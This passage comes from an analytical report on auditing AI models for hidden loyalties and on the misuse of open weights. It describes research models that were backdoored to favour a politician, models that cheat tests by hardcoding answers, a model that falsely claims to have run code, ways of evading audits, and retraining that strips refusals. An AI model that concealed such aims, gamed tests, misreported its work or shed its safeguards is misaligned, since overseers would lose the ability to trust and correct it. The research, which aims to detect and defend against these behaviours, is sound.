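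The best black-box tool had a similar weakness. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents but, judging by its overall average, only about 31% of the time on those trained on conversations. When conversation-trained models had also received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents the models that auditors will face. A company that planted a loyalty would presumably choose the kind that made it hardest to detect.

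The scoring is also generous. A regulator could do little with a list of ten suspicions, most of them wrong. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the same investigator would report one in a model that has none.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on to a model's weights that trains the model to report what it has learned. On AuditBench, it identified hidden behaviours better than every earlier method, including the black-box tools that had ranked highest. Fitting the add-on requires the weights or the developer's cooperation, so this result supports Casper and colleagues more than the original ranking did.

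### Evidence that an investigator overlooks

Several AuditBench tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. It arises partly because the agent didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue a text, it never did. The batch version of this tool worked far better because the helper model did the tedious part.

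A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target directly only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation. The honesty tool was worse because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

An auditor can have good evidence and still miss what it means. One set of models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Such clues are easy to recognise if you already know the answer, which is one reason to distrust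 methods that researchers have tried only on models whose secret they know.

Disclosing more material therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit. An inspector who received the care-home assistant's activations might see active features for "property" and "ownership" and dismiss them, since the assistant's job is to discuss homes. A stronger agent or an experienced person would probably make better use of the evidence than Haiku did, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

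### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage if a user with extreme views wanted to help that politician, and to refuse if the user supported someone else or had no extreme intentions. In tests, they acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but at most once in 100 conversations when the researchers substituted another politician.

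The auditors had only black-box tools. They used fixed sets of prompts, including some that asked direct questions, some that began the model's answer for it, and some that made it play the user. The researchers varied how much the auditors knew beforehand and checked every apparent success by hand.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty, all three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0 of 450 |
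| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and what triggers this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| Whom the model serves, but not the trigger | 21 of 450 |

Knowing the trigger didn't help auditors who lacked the politician's name. Auditors who knew the name did better, but they still exposed the loyalty in fewer than 5% of attempts. Each set had only ten prompts, which the auditors used three times each, so the attempts weren't all independent, and better prompts might have exposed the loyalty more often.

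The researchers also used Petri, which simulates a user over a longer conversation. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician's identity and the trigger. It then drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untouched model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, apparently because it would help almost anyone who pushed hard enough. An auditor who saw only those answers could have wrongly concluded that this model had a hidden loyalty.

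A fairer test changes only the name. When Petri ran this test on the 7-billion-weight model, the true principal stood out from four other politicians on three of Petri's four measures. The journalist's test of the care-home assistant works the same way.

In principle, an auditor could repeat this comparison for every plausible principal and trigger. With 50 possible principals, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 100,000 conversations, and the right trigger might not be among the 100. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. For a commercial model, the possible principals may include only the owner, a few executives and perhaps a government, but the possible triggers are much harder to list.

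### Reading the training data

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty into ordinary ones, in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. Haiku had no information about the politician or the trigger.

| Share of the data that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, how many taught the loyalty |
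|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 of the guilty ones on average, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half of them. That may not matter, because Lamerton and Roger argue in a post about the study that a single conversation in which an assistant gives practical advice on political violence has no innocent explanation and should trigger a full investigation. A person would have found such a conversation after reading at most seven.

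The success depends on how blatant these conversations were. Data that taught the care-home preference would contain thousands of polite recommendations, each of which would look harmless. A monitor that judged them one at a time would probably pass them all. The auditor would first have to suspect that ownership mattered, then count how often the examples favoured each chain.

Whether auditors find a loyalty also depends on how much of the training data teaches it. If one conversation in 1,000 taught the loyalty, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. An AI monitor could read a whole set of fine-tuning conversations, but the text used to train a model from scratch is vastly larger. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A more flexible loyalty may leave more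 evidence in the data. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of training examples to instill theirs, whereas teaching a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000.

In other cases the training data contains nothing suspicious. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined a model that had learned to express a love of cats from data consisting only of number sequences. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might use this kind of data to evade data checks altogether.

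An accident during the making of AuditBench shows how training data can help explain a fault that is already visible. Some of the models kept writing the user's next message after finishing their own. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this when an AI model scanned the investigators' transcripts, but they couldn't find the cause there. They found it in the training files, where about 11% of one set of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the files, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

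### Comparing a model with a clean one

Minder and colleagues found the love of cats by comparing the model with the version from before the extra training. They fed both versions the same unrelated web text, measured the average difference in their activations over the first few words, and translated that difference into words. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They tried the method on 33 models with narrow extra training. An AI investigator given these results identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on the details.

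The method requires the earlier version of the model, so outsiders can't use it if a developer releases only the finished weights. Mixing unrelated material into the extra training also removed most of the trace, so the method might do less well on the politician's models, which learned partly from ordinary conversations. Minder and colleagues take this result as a broader warning that narrowly trained laboratory models may be unrealistically easy to read.

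*LoyalLens*, a small research-sprint project that tried to detect loyalties from activations, has a related weakness. It distinguished loyal models perfectly from clean ones, even on questions unrelated to the principal. But each clean model had been trained on the same data as a loyal one, except for about 120 words or parts of words in the answers. An outside auditor wouldn't have such a closely matched model for comparison. The auditor would also have to know whom to suspect, because the signal that revealed loyalty to one principal didn't work for another.

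In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try to elicit hidden behaviours. The auditor trains the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small, random share of the model's adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should show it after less training than one that doesn't. If too many numbers can change, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

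This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean model they were built on, but the model loyal to Russia was not among the seven. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, an open-weight Qwen model's tendency to sometimes claim it has run computer code when it hasn't. Ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the score from unrestricted training for false claims about code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours it wasn't known to have.

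An auditor of the care-home assistant could train one copy to favour the owner's homes and another to favour a competitor's. If the first copy learned much faster, that would be suspicious, although the assistant might know more about the owner's chain. The method is promising for loyalties that depend on a code word, because the auditor wouldn't need to know the word. But someone would still have to think of testing for favouritism between care homes, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method doesn't strictly require open weights, since de facto white-box access would be enough.

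### Weights and records as evidence

These experiments suggest that publishing only a model's weights would expose few well-hidden loyalties, because most of the methods that worked well also needed something else, such as an earlier version of the model or a fairly specific suspicion. Open weights do let any number of people try the AuditBench techniques, and one of them might get lucky or start from a good hunch. People can also apply better methods as researchers invent them, even long after the release.

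Training records can give auditors a reason to suspect a hidden loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the monitor flagged an incriminating conversation without knowing whom the model served, while black-box auditors who also didn't know this found nothing. This is the clearest advantage of training records over the model's answers. The experiment doesn't directly compare records with weights, because Lamerton and Roger didn't try any white-box methods, which they think might succeed where the black-box methods failed.

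Auditors can also use records other than the training data. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an online essay, points out that an outsider who plants a loyalty has to pass through systems the defenders control, which leaves traces in logs, data and the code's change history. The argument is strongest against a spy or a rogue employee. The care-home owner controls the logs as well as the model, and could give auditors edited records unless someone outside the firm had kept copies or could prove which files went into training.

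Private disclosure to auditors may therefore be the best kind for finding a hidden loyalty. Auditors could examine the data, the logs and successive versions of the model without anyone publishing the weights, although open weights would let others check part of their work.

### Planted aims and real ones

All these results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might hide its loyalty better, or show it more consistently and so make it easier to notice. The investigators will also improve, and auditors can already use models far more capable than Haiku 4.5, which dates from October 2025.

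The researchers also planted most of the aims with a short burst of extra training. A company could spread a preference through months of training and would know which audits to expect. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found that deception can lead both black-box and white-box audits to confident wrong answers.

Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty depends heavily on how well it is concealed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is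 good evidence that auditors can catch careless or open misconduct, but provides little evidence about whether they can find a loyalty that someone has taken trouble to conceal.

Blue teams also have the advantage of usually knowing that there is something to find. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commercial models had a secret loyalty, and that an audit flagged 58% of those but also 10% of the other models. It would correctly flag about six models and wrongly flag 99. Each company would deny the charge whether or not it was true, and the auditor would need the companies' training records to find out which denials were true.

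## Tests of misuse: what released weights let attackers do

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for a hidden loyalty, but it also gives the model to people who want to break into companies or make weapons. To partly measure how much the weights help these attackers, researchers can do to a model what an attacker would do and test the result.

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can defend against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking its answers with a separate filter, watching for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts.

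Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once the weights are public. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, points out that people who run a model on their own hardware can switch off any filter and that nobody else sees what they ask. The developer can't choose its users either, because anyone can download the weights anonymously. Licences do little to help. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

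A model's refusals are trained into its weights, so they remain when the weights are released, but further training can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of such training consistently undo the methods developers have used to make safeguards last. Many attackers don't need to do this training themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss have appeared without its safeguards. People can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

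Attackers can also misuse hosted models. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and criminals sell access to other people's accounts. An attacker who couldn't download an open model would still have these options.

### The harm that a release adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their *marginal risk*, the harm they add beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already make possible.

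As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 criminals a year each try to break into a small company's network.

| What the criminals can use | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 50 |
| These, plus closed models they can trick or reach through resold accounts | 80 |
| All of these, plus a new open model | 90 |

The open model's marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, even though criminals might use it in most of the 90. That figure depends on the alternatives. If closed developers improved their safeguards so that closed models added only 5 break-ins instead of 30, and criminals with the open model still managed 90, the open model's marginal risk would rise to 35 without any change to the model.

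Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in total risk. If ten releases in a row each add 10 break-ins a year, each increase looks small, but the yearly total has grown by 100. The 10 is a net figure only if it subtracts the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model, and that number depends on how fast they can fix flaws.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

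Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether attackers could retrain the model until it reached the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

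In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) based their tests on an imagined attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

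The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

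The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security. More practice at hacking puzzles wouldn't fix those faults, but a better general model might.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High and added little to the risk from existing open models. The tests were a clear advance on earlier practice, in which developers mainly reported how often the released version refused. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they may have underestimated its danger in other ways, because their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and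 they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

OpenAI also set the danger level, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues object to this lack of outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small increases could eventually make open models dangerous.

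### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains less if the model never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering with gpt-oss, roughly halving the training text from several biology collections. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

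O'Brien and colleagues filtered more thoroughly, removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. In another version, they used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of related text, over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

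But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool might. A safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. Even the unfiltered model was weak to begin with, correctly answering only about half of a set of four-choice questions on the subject, when guessing would get a quarter right.

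In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi used ordinary medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then went a step further by adjusting the model once every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one.

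| Weights in the model | Text needed after filtering alone | Text needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with the size of the model, which is encouraging because dangerous models are far larger than these. The absolute numbers are less encouraging. The largest model learned from about 20 billion tokens, and by this measure an attacker could undo the suppression with about a ten-thousandth as much text. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and measures. The ability to predict medical papers is also far short of the ability to treat a patient, let alone make a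 weapon.

Developers of specialised gene and protein models also commonly filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Outsiders later retrained it on such viruses and improved some of its dual-use abilities (those useful for both medicine and weapons), but nobody knows how capable it would have been without the filter.

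A developer can try to stop a model from advising on a pathogen by removing the particular facts it would need. Hacking is harder to prevent this way because doing it well depends mostly on programming, planning and persistence, as the failures of gpt-oss showed, and few customers would want a model without those abilities.

### Modules that a developer can remove

With filtering, a developer must choose between a model that knows virology, which might help a terrorist, and one that doesn't, which is less useful to a vaccine laboratory. Training both costs twice as much. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, presents a method meant to produce both from a single training run.

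One method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. The virology knowledge collects in its module, so the developer can delete it later. An 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing modules worked about as well as training five separate filtered models, and the method needed a fifth as much training.

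The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance on the removed subjects, so a lower score means more thorough removal. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered ones 0.85. Filtering left the unlabelled virology papers in the main training set, whereas the modular model seems to have stored much of what it learned from them in its virology module.

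Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights, and the removal was more thorough in larger models. But their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens for retraining, and they expect an attacker with more tokens to recover part of the lost ability. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

For open releases, the developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. A laboratory could search for the care-home assistant's secret preference just as well in a copy with the virology module removed. Removing dangerous subjects could therefore keep much of the value of open weights to auditors while giving attackers less.

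It would also create a new inequality, because the company would keep the complete model and decide who else could use it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly envisages a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. That may be sensible for virology, but it is the situation Forethought warns about, in which a few people have an ability that everyone else lacks. Much would depend on whether outsiders could see and challenge the list of trusted users.

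### Government tests of newer models

The gpt-oss results cover the open models of 2025, and newer ones are much better at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that Jasser questioned about Chinese protests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

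By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a strong American model from June. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On a range that imitates a small company's network, with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither completed the hardest range. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

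Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Kimi's true success rate on that network could be from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos's from about 3% to 56%. But the result fits AISI's July estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since.

Equal scores may understate how much Kimi helps attackers. AISI switched off Mythos's safeguards for its tests, but a criminal using Anthropic's service would have to get past them. AISI tested Kimi as Moonshot offered it, and the model refused nothing. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, by contrast, o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks and was stronger than gpt-oss, so attackers had little reason to prefer gpt-oss. The marginal risk of open models in hacking has probably grown since then, because open models have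 improved and closed developers have become stricter.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers using programs that let an AI agent run an attack with little human help. Security professionals designed these programs to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

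The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. This is good evidence that open models contribute to real attacks. But the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use them rather than resellers, so its account can't show how many attacks would have happened without open models.

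The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited or the tools their AI agents used. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run in large numbers. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

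This suggests that AI's main contribution so far is to make familiar attacks easier, and these can still do great damage. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, had warned earlier that month that attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long. Defenders are finding flaws faster too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But an NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. Organisations that install updates late, as a small clinic might, also gain little from faster fixes.

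### How misuse could concentrate power

People often favour open weights because they want to spread power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as one benefit that more people can use and develop AI without depending on a handful of rich companies. Misuse could undo that benefit if a wave of attacks persuaded the public to accept emergency controls. A government might then ban open models, leaving capable AI in the hands of the few licensed companies that Howard feared, or it might monitor anyone with enough computing power to run one.

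The February essay considers the second possibility. Its author had asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, why it ignored open models. Kokotajlo replied that far more capable AI, working with government intelligence data, would probably discover any terrorists who used an open model to build a biological weapon. The author objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders will publicly defend and no country could impose alone. Such surveillance would itself be a powerful means of unaccountable control, because the people being watched could hardly inspect it.

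A would-be autocrat can also download weights. Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, but a ruler's engineers could remove those refusals as easily as criminals remove other refusals, and no company could cut off the service. The essay asserts that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance, but it describes no particular cases.

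The marginal risk also depends on which government gets the weights. China's government would gain little from released American weights, because Chinese companies already make the best open models. A poorer dictatorship with no AI industry would gain more. Its opponents could download the same model, but they would have fewer chips and no police force to act on its output.

### Acting before or after the first serious harm

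Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects open weights to prove unsustainable but would not campaign against them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, once one has begun. People who worry about AI should therefore, in Alexander's view, use their limited political influence only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late, such as a hostile superintelligence that would hide its intentions until it was ready. Alexander does not include criminal hacking among these dangers because, although it might cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Alexander also thinks a campaign for an earlier ban would probably fail, because Microsoft, Nvidia and more than a hundred other companies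 had backed open weights in a letter that July.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. Most attempts kill nobody, and AI will presumably make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An AI-assisted attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act.

This is the weakest part of the argument, as Alexander partly admits. Such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold. If terrorists attempt an attack once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that nobody tries during that year. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If they became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would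 fall to about 14%, which is still high if the next attack could start a pandemic.

People would also have to recognise the warning. A company that hosts a model may have a record of what an attacker asked, but an open model run on a private computer may leave none, so investigators might never learn that AI had helped. And a ban would stop new releases without deleting the copies people already had. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Alexander also replies that hacking will alarm governments before biology does. That may be right, but the autumn's attacks have not yet led to a ban, and a model that is harmless when used for hacking could still provide dangerous information about virology.

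The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking. Biology is also where removing knowledge before release seems most practical, so requiring it could prevent some of the worst harm without banning open weights. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system, in which developers of more capable models would have to demonstrate more safety before publishing them. Whoever set the thresholds would gain power over every developer, and established companies would have an interest in making them hard for newcomers to meet. Publishing the test results behind each decision, without the most dangerous details, would let others challenge it.

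## Incidents: hidden instructions and limits in deployed systems

Developers restrict their own models to prevent misuse, and they can hide those restrictions from the people affected, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In 2025, users noticed that someone had secretly changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and later that a new version looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. Researchers have also found political censorship in the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. These cases are real, whereas the audit games were staged, so they give some idea of how people discover hidden control in practice.

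### Fable 5's silent limit

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The launch announcement said that an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Users would see a notice whenever this happened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points to a fourth restriction, on page 13 of the system card, that the announcement left out. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the software that spreads training across many computers. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and users would see no notice.

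Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but an online essay, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), quotes the original in full. It gives three examples of how Anthropic could weaken the answers:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* are patterns of numbers that the company adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
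- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic did not say which method it would use for which requests.

The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers could therefore face heavy interference. If every organisation used Fable equally and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, about 30% of those organisations' requests would get weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to use such models more than other customers do.

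Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be inadequate for their models, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the ban does not stop customers who ignore it.

### Why a visible limit is easier to evade

This explains why Anthropic wanted a limit, but not why the company hid it. The essay suggests one reason. Many automated methods for getting past safeguards send a model thousands of slightly different prompts and keep the ones that work. AISI has published a method that improves its prompts based on whether a filter flags them. A notice that Opus has taken over gives such a program an immediate signal that its last attempt failed. The program gets much less information from an answer that is only slightly worse than it should have been.

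In a blog post of 11 June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a related explanation from Anthropic. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Users could not check that claim because they could not see the false positives. If the detector flagged 300 of every million requests, and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless requests, about 100 of the 300 would be mistakes, and nobody outside the company could report them. The essay warns that Anthropic would have less reason to fix such errors and could widen the limit without anyone noticing. It also asks why, if hidden limits work better, Anthropic did not hide its limits on cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more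 dangerous.

A hidden limit also disadvantages individual researchers more than rival companies, because they are less able to detect it. Suppose a limit cuts the share of programming tasks that Fable completes from 80% to 70%. A tester would need to run about 290 tasks with the limit and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large competitor could run that many, although it would have to find comparable tasks that did not trigger the limit. A graduate student whose experiment failed once could not tell whether the limit was the cause.

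### Criticism and reversal

People found the policy within hours because it was in the public system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 against closing models for safety, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

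Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepts that Anthropic was entitled to limit its product and calls its visible safeguards intellectually consistent. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asks why the company did not use the same kind of visible filter for AI research, and concludes that it mixed reasonable safety measures with quiet attempts to entrench its market position. Zvi Mowshowitz is more sympathetic, arguing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to build competitors, even if some were commercial, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

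Howard also proposed a different rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Howard's reasoning that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But a rival could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and so advance the frontier. The rule would do more to spread power than to slow progress, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the leader followed it.

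On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Users would now be told when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model's programming interface would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new filters. One reader of the essay soon got a notice of the switch while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they would not have known otherwise.

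Anthropic kept the limit itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company now also defended it on national security grounds, saying that Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their chips. People affected could see the control and complain about individual mistakes, but the company still decided what counted as frontier development. Anthropic did not say in its apology who had received weakened answers in the meantime.

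Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) discloses in a change log at the front that the company replaced the passage, but the new section on safeguards describes only the new arrangement. A later section on the model's welfare says that the original limit modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running, and that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated failures of reasoning, which Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The released version did not increase this distress. Users might have noticed those failures, so by removing them the company may also have removed a clue that the limit existed.

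### The unauthorised changes to Grok

Users learned of Fable's hidden limit because its developer documented it, but they discovered Grok's hidden instruction because it produced absurd answers. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on Musk's social network, X. The replies returned to normal after a few hours.

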